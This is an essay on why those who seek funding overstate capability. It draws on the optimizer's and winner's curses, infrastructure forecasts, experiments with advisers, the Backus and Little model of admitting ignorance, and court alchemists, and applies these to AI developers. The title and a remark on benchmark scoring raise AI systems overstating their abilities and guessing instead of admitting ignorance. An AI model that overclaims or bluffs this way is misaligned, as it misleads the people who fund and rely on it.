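# Why AI developers and AI systems overstate what they can do to those who fund and employ them

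## How choosing the boldest promise produces overclaiming

A patron (a ruler, government, investor or large customer whose money a developer depends on) can seldom test a promise before paying for it, so it compares the promises on offer and takes the best. Choosing this way is enough to produce overclaims (statements of capability stronger than the evidence supports), even if every developer is honest.

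Suppose several developers compete for a contract. Each would deliver 60 units of whatever the patron wants, but none of them knows this. Each promises what it honestly estimates it can deliver. The estimates have random errors that are as likely to be high as low, with a standard deviation of 10 units, so about two in three fall between 50 and 70. The patron hires the developer that promises the most. If only one developer bids, the promise averages 60, and the patron gets, on average, what it expected. The winning promise averages 65.6 with two bidders, 71.6 with five and 75.4 with ten, but the winner still delivers 60.

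Every bidder here has honestly reported what they believe. But with ten bidders, there is an 82% chance that at least one estimate exceeds 70, and the patron chooses the highest. This is a selection effect, a bias that comes from choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates. The winning figure becomes an overclaim when somebody reads it as a forecast of what the winner will deliver. The first rival raises the winning promise the most, by 5.6 units, while the tenth bidder adds only about half a unit.

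James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006, and the averages above are rescaled from theirs. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner with the developer who would deliver the most. The winner promised at least as much as that developer and will deliver no more, so the winner's shortfall must be at least as large. The best developer's estimate is unbiased, so its shortfall averages zero. The winner's shortfall therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever the patron has some chance of picking the wrong developer.

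The patron's disappointment is greatest when the developers are identical. Real differences between them reduce it, though by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. If three developers would deliver 50, 60 and 70 units, the patron picks the right one 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 5.4 units on average, where the original table implied 2.2. The disappointment falls to about 2 units only when the gaps reach 20 units. Shared errors also weaken the effect of choosing the highest estimate. If all the developers rely on the same mistaken assumption, their estimates rise and fall together, and choosing the highest no longer singles out the luckiest developer.

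### The winner's curse

The oil industry had met this problem decades earlier. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why companies that had bought drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico were earning less than they had planned. A tract is worth roughly the same to every company, but their experts' estimates differ, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to win the auction. *The Winner's Curse* (1988), by the economist Richard Thaler, quotes the engineers as saying that a bidder who beats 50 others should feel ill. Thaler distinguished two forms of the curse. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth, or it may make a profit but earn less than it expected.

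In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler thought this was consistent with the winner's curse but didn't prove it. A classroom experiment gives cleaner evidence. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overbidding, but the winning bid averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions. Evidence from the Gulf leases is more mixed. One analysis found that companies lost money on average, and another found that they made a profit, using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices. Even in the second analysis, 12 of the 18 firms or consortia would have done better by bidding less.

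A fully rational bidder would anticipate this and bid below its own estimate, lowering its bid further as the number of rivals grows. People tend to do the reverse. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin that Thaler reviews, groups of three to five bidders made money. Groups of six or seven bid more aggressively and lost 88 cents per auction, although rational bidding theory predicted a profit of $4.68.

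Those bidders were risking their own money. A contest of promises is worse because a developer that overpromises mostly loses the patron's money. Unless the contract makes the winner pay for a shortfall, the developer has little reason to promise less than it believes it can deliver. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that if bidders differ in optimism as well as in luck, the contest selects for optimism. A patron who always takes the highest figure will therefore end up with developers who are sincere but too optimistic.

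### Reading a promise sceptically

Smith and Winkler's remedy treats each promise as a noisy measurement and pulls it towards the average of the field. The corrected figure is a weighted mean:

corrected estimate = α × promise + (1 − α) × average

α = 1 / (1 + noise² / spread²)

Noise is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates, and spread is the standard deviation of what the developers would deliver. Suppose the developers would deliver 60 on average, with a spread of 10 and noise of 10. Then α is one half, and the patron should expect 67.7 from a developer who promises 75.4, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. If the noise doubles to 20, α drops to one fifth and the patron should expect about 63 from the same promise. In the opening example the developers do not differ at all, so α is zero and the patron should expect 60 whatever anyone promises.

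When every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage changes what the patron should expect but not the ranking. It can change the ranking when some developers know less than others about what they can deliver. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a donor choosing among 30 charities that were equally good on average, half of which had estimates with errors four times as wide as the rest. Ranking by raw estimate, the donor picked a poorly measured charity 93% of the time, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring that group. With shrinkage (α was 0.8 for the well-measured charities and 0.2 for the others), the donor picked a well-measured charity 90% of the time and did better than under any of the simpler rules. Similarly, a patron who compares developers' raw promises will tend to hire from among those who know least about what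 they can deliver.

α is hard to estimate. A patron sees promises, not the true spread of abilities, and for a new technology there may be no record from which to estimate either number. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the guarantee of zero average disappointment also depends on the assumed spread being right. A patron who overestimates how much developers differ will shrink too little. The same post describes a way around this problem, in which the patron gets two independent estimates for each candidate and uses one to choose and the other to budget. The budget figure then has no selection bias, but the choice is based on only half the evidence.

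How much a patron needs to correct an estimate depends on how it will use it. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several methods on simulated experiments and found none that was best for every purpose. The raw estimates did well for picking the best option but were misleading as predictions of what the winner would achieve, especially when the options were similar. A patron can therefore reasonably hire the bidder who promises the most and still be wrong to believe the promise. Likewise, when a developer submits many versions of a model to a benchmark and publishes the best score, a patron can reasonably choose that version and still be wrong to believe the score.

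### When bidders know the rule

So far every developer has reported an honest estimate. Suppose one of the ten corrects its estimate for the optimizer's curse and promises 60, which is exactly what it will deliver. It now wins only if all nine rivals happen to draw estimates below 60, so the correction cuts its chance of winning from one in ten to one in 512.

Exaggeration wins contracts just as reliably. With two bidders, a developer that adds 10 units to its honest estimate beats a candid rival about 76% of the time. The rival can restore even odds by adding 10 units too, but then both promises are 10 units above the honest estimates. A patron who knows that everyone pads by 10 can subtract it, but this hurts any developer that does not pad, because the patron will discount its honest figure too. Developers need not be unusually dishonest for this to happen, because candid ones lose contracts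 and then either start padding or leave the field.

### Railways, bridges and roads

The best-known data on promises made to win public money come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar who has spent decades comparing forecasts for large projects with their results. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), first published in 2006, reports that rail projects cost on average 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Rail lines attracted about half the passengers predicted. Road traffic was nearly 10% above forecast on average, with large errors in both directions. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found no sign that cost forecasts had improved over some seventy years.

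Flyvbjerg offers two explanations, optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. Planners with optimism bias sincerely expect their own project to go well and overlook how such projects usually go, a tendency that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy. In strategic misrepresentation, promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits because projects that look good on paper get funded. Flyvbjerg gives this second explanation more weight where competition for funds and political pressure are strong. He argues that honest technical errors would scatter around zero, and that merely optimistic planners would have learned from their mistakes over seventy years.

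Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference-class forecasting, relies on the record of similar projects instead of the details of the new one. The forecaster gathers finished projects, works out how far their results departed from their forecasts, and places the new project within that distribution. In 2004 reviewers tried this on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter estimated £320 million, but the record of earlier rail projects implied a budget of about £400 million for an 80% chance of not exceeding it. The method resembles shrinkage but has a practical advantage. Because it uses actual outcomes, it corrects for luck, optimism and lying without the patron having to find out which of them affected the forecast. It does little about the incentive to lie, so Flyvbjerg also wants penalties for bad forecasts and private investors with their own money at risk.

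*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) argues that results can be biased even when forecasters are honest, applying the optimizer's curse to public works. If governments choose projects partly because they look cheap, the chosen ones will overrun on average even when the forecasts for all candidates are unbiased. To estimate the size of this effect, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's national plan, treated the official figures as the truth, added random errors, and selected the 100 proposals with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%, and errors of 50% produced about 30%. When only a tenth of the proposals could succeed, errors of 40% produced overruns of almost 40%. Average overruns in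 21 published studies range from zero to 50%, so selection alone could account for most of the observed overruns.

The two economists showed only that selection could produce the bias, since they chose the size of the errors themselves, and they say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument, not his conclusion. Their point weakens his appeal to seventy years without improvement, because selection produces the same bias as long as forecasts stay noisy, even if the forecasters are honest. Selection explains the demand figures less well. Roads also compete for funds, yet their traffic did not fall short of forecast, while rail ridership fell short by half. Perhaps traffic forecasts matter less in choosing roads, or new roads attract drivers whom nobody predicted. Still, such a large gap between roads and rail makes it hard to believe that luck and selection alone explain the rail shortfall.

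Other critics question the data, because a large part of the measured overrun depends on which forecast the researcher starts from, and projects legitimately change as planners design them. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Estimates for those that moved from early to late planning between two plans rose by 28% on average. From the decision to build until completion, costs rose by only 7%. A minority of projects with enormous increases accounted for most of the growth. The low figures therefore date from the stage when projects compete for a place in the plan, and the government almost never removes a project once it is in. Eliasson mainly blames this early lock-in, which leaves society with the wrong projects and rewards those who stand to benefit for underestimating costs.

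That also limits what Flyvbjerg's remedy can do. Adding the same percentage to every estimate corrects the total budget but doesn't change the ranking, and so doesn't change which projects are chosen. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that demanding a higher ratio of benefits to costs even increases the average disappointment, because a project then needs more luck to be chosen. The projects chosen this way are still better on average than projects picked at random. Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny works. Eliasson cites one study in which overruns fell after Britain adopted reference-class forecasting, and others in which they fell sharply after Norway began having external reviewers check the initial cost estimates.

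### Advisers competing for clients

Experiments can show what happens when there are fewer competitors, which public works projects cannot. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore (2011) had volunteers sell advice to other volunteers. Advisers overstated their certainty, and this helped them sell. They did so more when they competed with other sellers than when each adviser was paired with a single customer.

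*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press account on Crossing Wall Street, describes what appears to be the same research. Guessers earned money for judging people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four advisers, and before buying they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weight the adviser favoured. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers responded by giving more and more precise answers over the rounds. The escalation disappeared when guessers had only one adviser and decided whether to buy. This suggests that competition caused the escalation, not just a general human liking for confidence.

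In later rounds, guessers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. A short track record is also weak protection against overclaiming. Suppose all four advisers claim near-certainty and each is right 60% of the time. After three rounds, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them will have a perfect record and look like an expert.

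Clients do not necessarily dislike uncertainty or punish advisers who admit to it. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) tested this in eleven studies with 4,806 participants, who forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. Advisers who cast doubt on their own competence by saying they were "not sure" got worse ratings, as earlier research would predict. But participants did not mark advisers down for giving a range, confidently stating a probability such as 70%, or calling one outcome more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

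Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) varied whether people could find out how accurate an adviser had been. When participants saw the record, confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave confident, inaccurate ones low ratings for credibility. When the record was missing or cost money to see, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less willing to pay for a confident adviser's record than for a hesitant one's, so confidence discouraged the check that would expose inaccurate advisers.

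In experiments with mock jurors that Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues published in 2007, a witness who had been sure of everything lost more credibility over an error than a witness who had been less sure of the point that turned out to be wrong. A later series (2019) found that this penalty depends on how people express their confidence, which matters for anyone who sells technology. Overconfident people made a better first impression than cautious ones. Once participants learned how the people they were judging had performed, they rated those who had put their confidence into words below the cautious. But people who had conveyed confidence only through their manner stayed ahead, because they had never said anything that the results could contradict.

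These findings conflict less than they seem to. Overconfident advisers win when buyers compare rivals side by side and see the stated confidence before the substance, and when checking is slow, expensive or impossible. Candid advisers can compete when the buyer sees the record in time to act on it, the original claim was definite enough to be proved wrong, and the adviser presents the uncertainty as a fact about the world instead of a confession of weakness. In the weight-guessing game, patchy feedback was not enough to make candour competitive when a confident rival was always available. A government choosing a railway is in a worse position than the guessers were, because it buys once and learns the passenger numbers a decade later, by which time the forecasters have usually moved on to other work.

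## Why experts avoid saying "I don't know"

Experts may overclaim even without competition. A government's only adviser may want the same policy as the government and still claim to know something that nobody knows. Incompetent experts are ignorant more often than competent ones, so a patron who hears "I don't know" has some reason to think less of the speaker, which gives the adviser a reason to avoid saying it.

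Backus and Little (2020) built a formal model of this problem in *I Don't Know*. They found that experts who care about their reputation will not admit ignorance just because someone later checks their predictions, but they may if someone checks whether anyone could have answered the question.

### The model

In the running example, the head of an environmental agency has to decide how strictly to regulate a chemical but doesn't know whether it harms people, so she asks an expert. The expert is either competent or incompetent and knows which. The question is answerable if the scientific literature settles it and unanswerable otherwise.

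A competent expert learns the answer if the question has one, and otherwise learns that it is unanswerable. An incompetent expert learns nothing, not even whether the question has an answer. The expert then says "harmful", "harmless" or "I don't know", and the agency head sets her policy. Later she may check the advice, and she revises her estimate of the probability that the expert is competent. This estimate is the expert's reputation, which is all he cares about in the basic model.

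The agency head would benefit from hearing "I don't know". If regulation runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and the truth is 0 (harmless) or 1 (harmful), the policy scores

1 − (regulation − truth)²

When a policymaker has no information and the odds are even, half-strength regulation scores 0.75 whatever the truth is. Full regulation or none scores either 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. An expert who bluffs instead of admitting ignorance therefore pushes her towards a gamble. Bluffing also makes her discount the advice of experts who do know the answer.

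Suppose that half of experts are competent, that competent experts can answer 70% of questions, and that incompetent experts can answer none. Out of 100 consultations, 50 would involve an incompetent expert, 35 a competent expert with an answerable question, and 15 a competent expert with an unanswerable one. If every expert were candid, 65 consultations would end in "I don't know", and only 15 of those would involve a competent expert. The admission would therefore cut an expert's reputation, meaning the probability that they are competent, from 0.5 to 15/65, or about 0.23.

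### Why checking outcomes is not enough

If nobody ever checks, an expert who doesn't know the answer can claim to know it. While everyone else is candid, only competent experts make that claim, so making it lets him look fully competent.

Checking afterwards whether the prediction came true doesn't deter an expert who doesn't know the answer from guessing, even though he will be wrong half the time. If he guesses wrong, the agency head learns only that he didn't know, which she would also have learned if he had admitted it. His reputation falls to 0.23 either way. If he guesses right, he looks fully competent, with a reputation of 1. His expected reputation from guessing is therefore at least 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.23, or about 0.62, compared with 0.23 from admitting he doesn't know, so he guesses.

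Once every ignorant expert guesses, a correct answer is less impressive, because the agency head knows that some correct answers are lucky. It now earns a reputation of 0.63, and a wrong answer still earns 0.23. A guesser can expect 0.43 on average, which is still well above 0.23. (Many tests of language models have a similar flaw, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero.)

The argument works only if the agency head judges a wrong answer no more harshly than an admission of ignorance. Backus and Little justify this by assuming that experts who face the same incentives behave the same way. A competent expert can guess no better than an incompetent one on an unanswerable question, so both will guess equally often, and the agency head cannot tell from a wrong guess whether the expert is competent.

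Real patrons may be harsher on wrong answers. The mock jurors in the previous section punished a confident error more than a hesitant one. But even if any wrong answer reduced the expert's reputation to zero, a guess in the example would still be worth 0.5 on average, more than twice as much as admitting ignorance. Harsh punishment discourages guessing only when most experts who don't know the answer are competent people facing unanswerable questions. If nine experts in ten were competent and half of all questions were unanswerable, saying "I don't know" would leave an expert with a reputation of 0.82, and he would have no reason to risk it on a guess.

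### Checking whether the question was answerable

When a question can't be answered, a competent expert's one advantage over an incompetent one is knowing that it can't. The expert gets no credit for this under an outcome check, but does under an answerability check, in which the agency head finds out whether anyone could have answered the question with the knowledge available at the time.

Such a check leads the competent expert to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, because he knows it will show that the question could not be answered and that he was right to say so. If he claimed to know whether the chemical is harmful, the check would expose him as a pretender, even if his guess happened to be right.

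An incompetent expert may still guess. He doesn't know what the check will show, and saying "I don't know" ruins his reputation if the question turns out to be answerable, because a competent expert would have known the answer. In the example, that happens 70% of the time, while a guess ruins his reputation only 30% of the time. His expected reputation is 0.35 if he guesses and at most 0.30 if he says "I don't know", so he always guesses. Only competent experts ever say "I don't know", so saying it becomes a sign of competence.

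Whether incompetent experts admit ignorance depends on the share of experts who are competent, p, and the share of questions that are answerable. They always admit it when the share of answerable questions is at most p/(1 + p), and never do when it is 1/(1 + p) or more. With p at one half, these limits are one third and two thirds. Between the limits, incompetent experts sometimes guess, and they guess more often as answerable questions become more common. An increase in answerable questions can therefore make decisions worse. If their share rises from a third to a half, the average policy score falls from 0.792 to 0.781, because the harm from extra guessing outweighs the benefit of extra knowledge.

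Backus and Little's *Supplemental Information* (2020) also covers a patron who checks both outcomes and answerability. The table below applies the equations to the worked example, assuming that experts care at least slightly about the policy itself. An expert who knows the answer but neither cares about the policy nor faces an outcome check has no reason to report that answer instead of its opposite. The last column shows how much advice improves the average policy score, as a share of the improvement if every expert were candid.

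| What the patron checks | Competent expert, unanswerable question | Incompetent expert | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guesses | Guesses | 35% |
| Outcome | Guesses | Guesses | 35% |
| Answerability | Says "I don't know" | Guesses | 41% |
| Both | Says "I don't know" | Says "I don't know" a fifth of the time | 47% |

The answerability check makes every competent expert candid, but it improves decisions only a little because just 15 of the 100 consultations involve a competent expert with an unanswerable question. Another 50 involve an incompetent expert, who keeps guessing.

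### How realistic the assumptions are

Most experts care about more than their reputation. If they care enough about the policy, they will be candid whatever the patron checks. Every expert in the example will be candid only if the policy score matters to them about 3.1 times as much as their reputation when the patron checks nothing, 2.2 times as much with an answerability check, and 1.5 times as much with an outcome check. An outcome check therefore works better for experts who care a good deal about the policy. Among those who care less, it produces no candour, while an answerability check still makes the competent ones candid.

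Checking whether a question was answerable can even make full candour harder to achieve. If nine in ten experts are competent and three in four questions are answerable, full candour requires experts to care 2.1 times as much about policy as about reputation with the check, but only 1.2 times as much without it. Without the check, an incompetent expert in such a field can say "I don't know" and pass for one of the many competent experts who faced an impossible question, but the check reveals when the question was answerable.

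Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether experts who care about their reputation report honestly. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) gave volunteers private information about an uncertain event. Each volunteer sent a report to an evaluator, who compared it with what happened and judged how well informed the volunteer was. Misreporting was pervasive, even where honesty could have been a stable strategy. An earlier version of the paper also found that a large fraction of reports were truthful when honesty was not to the volunteers' advantage, which suggests that some people have a taste for honesty that the basic model leaves out. Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023) report that when computers played the evaluators, volunteers learned to tell the truth if the event was highly uncertain and the evaluator was credulous.

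The experimenters are more hopeful about outcome checks than Backus and Little are. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari advises evaluators to tie an expert's reputation to the accuracy of past statements, because this gives experts a strong incentive to reveal what they know. The two views are compatible, because the experiment tested whether people pass on information they have, and Backus and Little agree that outcome checks can help with that. They are pessimistic about experts who have no information to pass on.

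The model also assumes that the patron and the expert meet only once. In the example, a competent expert who guesses at unanswerable questions will be right 85% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time, so a patron who checks outcomes can usually tell them apart after a few dozen questions. But this does not make either of them candid, because on each new question a wrong guess is still no worse for the expert than admitting ignorance. When the patron is unlikely to hire the expert again, Backus and Little suggest paying a flat fee. The expert then has little reputation to protect, but also little reason to work hard.

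The model assumes that experts either know the answer or know nothing. The supplement also lets incompetent experts sometimes learn the answer, and an outcome check still does not make everyone honest. A more problematic assumption is that incompetent experts know they are incompetent. Many do not, and no check will make them admit ignorance they are unaware of.

The patron must also be able to tell whether a question could have been answered, which is the hardest requirement to meet. Backus and Little suggest several ways to do this. Peer reviewers can judge whether a study could have settled a question, even if they do not try to settle it themselves. Other experts can say whether the evidence comes from anecdotes or randomised trials, and whether anyone has replicated it. Sometimes events show that a question was unanswerable, as when an accident nobody could have foreseen decides a very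 close election. All of these checks are imperfect, and reviewers also have reputations to protect. Asking reviewers only whether the evidence is solid helps, because it does not tempt them to guess at the answer.

### Answerability checks for claims about future AI

Suppose a developer tells a ministry that its AI system will do the work of a junior tax inspector within two years. The ministry would have to wait two years to check the outcome, but it could check sooner whether the question was answerable, meaning whether anyone could have known the answer when the developer made the claim. It could ask for the evidence behind the forecast and have researchers independent of the developer assess it. They would look for several years of measurements on similar work, a reasonably steady trend, and earlier forecasts by the same method that came true. If they found only an impressive demonstration,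 they could report that nobody was in a position to promise a date, whether or not the system later succeeded.

The ministry should have the evidence assessed when the developer makes the claim, because people who know the outcome tend to think it was predictable. If only the company has the relevant measurements, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a question is unanswerable or only insiders can answer it.

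For some claims, nobody can check whether the question was answerable. One example is the date when AI will be able to replace the best scientists, which has no close precedent, and experts disagree about which evidence bears on it. If the day arrives, everyone will learn who named the right date, but not whether that person knew or was lucky. Disagreement among experts does not prove that a question is unanswerable, because incompetent experts who guess will disagree about answerable questions too. Agreement is weak evidence that a question is answerable if all the experts rely on the same assumption. The patron can therefore check only the outcome, and the model predicts that in this case no expert who cares mainly about reputation will say "I don't know".

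By contrast, testing a system can settle most claims about what it can do today, so a developer who doesn't know usually hasn't run the tests. For these claims, a patron needs to check whether the developer's answer is right more than whether the question can be answered.

### The lure of incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has collected many real cases of experts who claim to know more than they do. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, argues that economists routinely publish exact figures that their data cannot support, and that they do so because candour is unrewarding. He distinguishes six forms of false certainty:

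- conventional certitude, a figure that people generally accept as true although it may not be
- dueling certitudes, contradictory findings that rest on different assumptions
- conflating science and advocacy, or choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed in advance
- wishful extrapolation, which relies on untenable assumptions to extend findings to new circumstances
- illogical certitude, a conclusion that rests on an error of logic
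- media overreach, premature or exaggerated reporting of research

His main example of conventional certitude is the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how proposed American laws would affect the federal budget. In March 2010 the Office and a congressional tax committee predicted that President Obama's health-care reform, together with a companion act, would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In 2017 they predicted that a partial repeal would reduce them by $337 billion. The 2017 letter included a warning that the estimates were uncertain, but no range. An economist writing about similar estimates for tax changes thought one could often honestly report a figure twice or half the published one.

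Congress's expectations can explain why the Budget Office gave single figures, whereas the selection effect described earlier cannot, because nobody was bidding against the Office. A former director told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased if the Office expressed uncertainty. The economist Oskar Morgenstern described more direct pressure in 1963. He wrote that statistical agencies defended their figures beyond reason because Congress had more than once threatened their funding when it suspected that the figures were not perfectly accurate.

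The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of American economic growth a month after each quarter ends, filling gaps in the data by extending past trends. It then revises the figure for years. The Bureau could easily use the public record of past revisions to show how far a first estimate usually moves. It publishes single figures instead, and its staff say this is because most users prefer them.

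Confident but contradictory conclusions often come from research on contested policies. In the 1990s two American research institutes, RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, each estimated the cost of cutting cocaine use by 1%. RAND concluded that treating users was far more effective than any attempt to restrict supply. The other institute concluded that intercepting the drug near its source was at least as effective as treatment. Advocates of each policy cited the study that suited them. Research on laws that let people carry concealed handguns is just as divided, with some studies finding that the laws reduced violent crime by 5 to 8% and others finding no effect or an increase.

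The National Research Council then carried out something close to an answerability check. One committee examined both cocaine studies and found that neither gave a credible estimate. Another reviewed the handgun research and concluded that the existing evidence could not show what effect the laws had, and that more analysis of the same kind was unlikely to resolve the question. Neither committee had to decide which side was right. But the cocaine review appeared in 1999, five years after the RAND study, too late for policymakers who needed the advice sooner.

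Researchers can also avoid saying "I don't know" by answering a different question. Trials of heart drugs may precisely measure blood pressure and cholesterol, although doctors want to know about heart attacks and strokes. Manski calls this sacrificing relevance for certitude. It misleads readers only if they mistake what was measured for what they want to know, but they often do.

### Can decision-makers use ranges?

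Economists who advise governments often tell Manski that their clients can't cope with uncertainty. He repeats a story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied that ranges were for cattle and that he wanted a number.

Manski finds little support for this defence in psychology. Psychologists treat intolerance of uncertainty as part of an anxiety disorder that affects 3 to 7% of people at some point in their lives. People in experiments tend to be overconfident, but they seldom claim complete certainty. Some institutions already publish their uncertainty. The Bank of England draws its growth forecasts as a widening fan of possible outcomes, and climate scientists work hard to quantify the uncertainty in their projections. Manski suggests that the Budget Office publish a low and a high figure for each bill, and keep a single figure for the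 federal accounts if it needs one.

The clinical evidence is weaker than it looks, because a politician may cope with uncertainty and still prefer an adviser who doesn't mention it, since a single number is easier to defend in a debate. The experiments on advice described earlier are more relevant. People in them accepted ranges and probabilities when the adviser stated them confidently.

There is also a more practical defence, that assuming a single future saves effort. Manski works out when this is reasonable. Let q be the probability that the assumed future is the true one, and score every option from 0 to 1. If the best option in that future scores B and the next best scores N, then weighing all the possible futures can improve the expected result by at most

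q × N + (1 − q) − q × B

or by nothing if this is negative. With B at 0.8 and N at 0.6, a patron who is 90% sure of the assumed future gains nothing from further analysis. One who is only 50% sure could gain as much as 0.4. The shortcut is safe for people who are nearly certain already, so it can't justify pretending to be. A patron who treats a forecast as fact also sees no reason to pay for further research or to spread its bets.

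Manski accepts single figures where a decision requires one, as when Congress allocates seats to the states by population. Even then, he argues, the agency that publishes the figure should explain how it arrived at it and how wrong it might be, not just give a general warning. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski complained that researchers had acknowledged the uncertainties of the pandemic in words but had not measured them well, which left governments unable to compare policies.

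His replies concern whether false certainty is good for society. He mentions that researchers may also overclaim to advance their careers, but sets this aside because it gives society no reason to encourage overclaiming. An official who accepts all his arguments may still expect to lose funding by publishing a range, and only the patron can change that. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes one way a patron can do this. When decision-makers insist on a yes or no about whether a food is safe, they can first define how certain they need to be. The scientists can then answer without claiming to be sure.

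## How a promise survives contrary evidence: court alchemists and the X-ray laser

Once a patron has paid for a bold promise, years may pass before anyone knows whether it will come true. Signs of trouble usually appear much sooner, as trials fail, deadlines slip and the people doing the work begin to doubt it, but the promise can survive them. In the sixteenth century, German princes hanged alchemists who failed to make gold, yet other alchemists kept promising it. In the 1980s the physicist Edward Teller told the American government that a laser powered by a nuclear bomb might destroy every land-based Soviet missile, and the manager who tried to correct him ended up leaving his post.

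### What alchemists promised German princes

Many rulers in the Holy Roman Empire, the patchwork of states that covered most of central Europe, employed alchemists. Besides trying to make gold, alchemists worked as physicians, apothecaries, glassmakers and mining experts, according to Voltmer (2020), in a review of *Anna Zieglerin and the Lion's Blood*. A prince who owned mines had good reason to pay someone who could get more silver out of poor ore. Tara Nummedal, a historian at Brown University, argues in *Alchemy and Authority in the Holy Roman Empire* (2007) that alchemists supplied essential skills for the princes' economic plans. This work also made the promise of gold easier to believe. Someone who had improved a smelter might plausibly also know how to turn iron into gold, and chemists did not work out until long afterwards why no chemical process can do this.

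Nummedal (2008) explains in *Contracting the philosopher's stone* that patrons worried about hiring a false alchemist but had few obvious ways to recognise one. To limit the risk, a prince could ask for a small trial before committing himself, sign a contract that fixed what the alchemist would produce and by when, and have officials supervise the laboratory.

These precautions could not show whether the process would ever work. A small trial might yield gold because the starting metal already contained a little, or because the alchemist had slipped some in. An alchemist who missed a deadline could blame impure materials or a bad furnace and ask for more time. Ordinary smelting goes wrong for the same reasons, so the excuse might be true. A supervisor could prevent theft of the silver but could not tell whether a half-finished process was working, because nobody had ever seen one succeed.

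The most notorious failure happened at the court of Duke Julius of Braunschweig-Wolfenbüttel in northern Germany. Julius was a capable ruler who reorganised his government, founded a university and, as *The Politics of Alchemy in Reformation Germany* recounts, launched ambitious economic programmes. In 1571 he took in Philipp Sömmering, a Lutheran pastor who had turned to alchemy a few years earlier, along with Anna Zieglerin and her husband, Heinrich Schombach. They were to make the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold.

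Zieglerin soon promised more than gold. She gave the duke recipes for a golden oil she called lion's blood, which she said would help to make the stone, cure leprosy and make all kinds of matter grow and ripen faster. It would also strengthen her body so that she could bear a new, long-lived race of humans, one child every few weeks. The father would be Count Carl of Oettingen, whom she described as a master alchemist and the son of the physician Paracelsus. Nobody at court could question the count because Zieglerin had invented him.

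The oil never appeared. Julius asked for the return of 2,000 thalers he had advanced, Sömmering fled, and Julius had the group arrested. After a trial of almost a year, the court sentenced six people to death in February 1575 for crimes that included fraud, theft, sorcery and murder.

It is hard to say how much their failure contributed to their executions. Almost everything historians know about Zieglerin comes from interrogations during the trial. Voltmer thinks the records could support seeing her as a devout alchemist, a gifted impostor, a poisoner or a scapegoat for the men around her. Older favourites at court also resented the group, and the duke's wife, Hedwig, distrusted Zieglerin from early on.

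### Why executions did not end the promises

A patron could treat a broken contract as fraud and send the alchemist to the gallows, and German courts tried many alchemists between 1575 and 1606. The most elaborate execution, in 1597, was that of Georg Honauer, a goldsmith in his mid-twenties who posed as a nobleman and promised to turn iron into gold for Duke Friedrich I of Württemberg. Honauer ran away, and the duke's men brought him back. According to The Public Domain Review's *The Gilded Gallows of Georg Honauer (1597)*, the duke clearly still wanted to believe him and let him try again. When the second attempt failed, Friedrich had a gallows built from the roughly 25 hundredweight of iron that Honauer was supposed to transmute, and had it covered in gold. According to museum-digital, an online catalogue of German museum collections, the gallows cost 3,000 gulden, and printed broadsheets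 spread the news as a warning. Friedrich later hanged more goldmakers in Stuttgart, the last in 1606.

The threat of hanging probably deterred only alchemists who expected to fail. Princeton University Library's *Philosophers or Frauds?* notes that there is little evidence of deliberate alchemical fraud, and an alchemist who believed he had the recipe had no reason to fear a contract that would hang him for failure. The threat would have driven away the cautious and the knowing cheats, leaving princes to choose among the most confident.

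The threat also made it dangerous for alchemists to admit they had changed their minds. Suppose an alchemist has spent the prince's advance and begins to suspect that the process does not work. If he confesses, he has broken his contract and may hang. If he asks for six more months, he might still succeed or escape, or the prince might lose interest. If confession means certain death, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of any of these is worth taking. A prince who merely dismissed alchemists for confessing would have heard the bad news earlier and lost less money.

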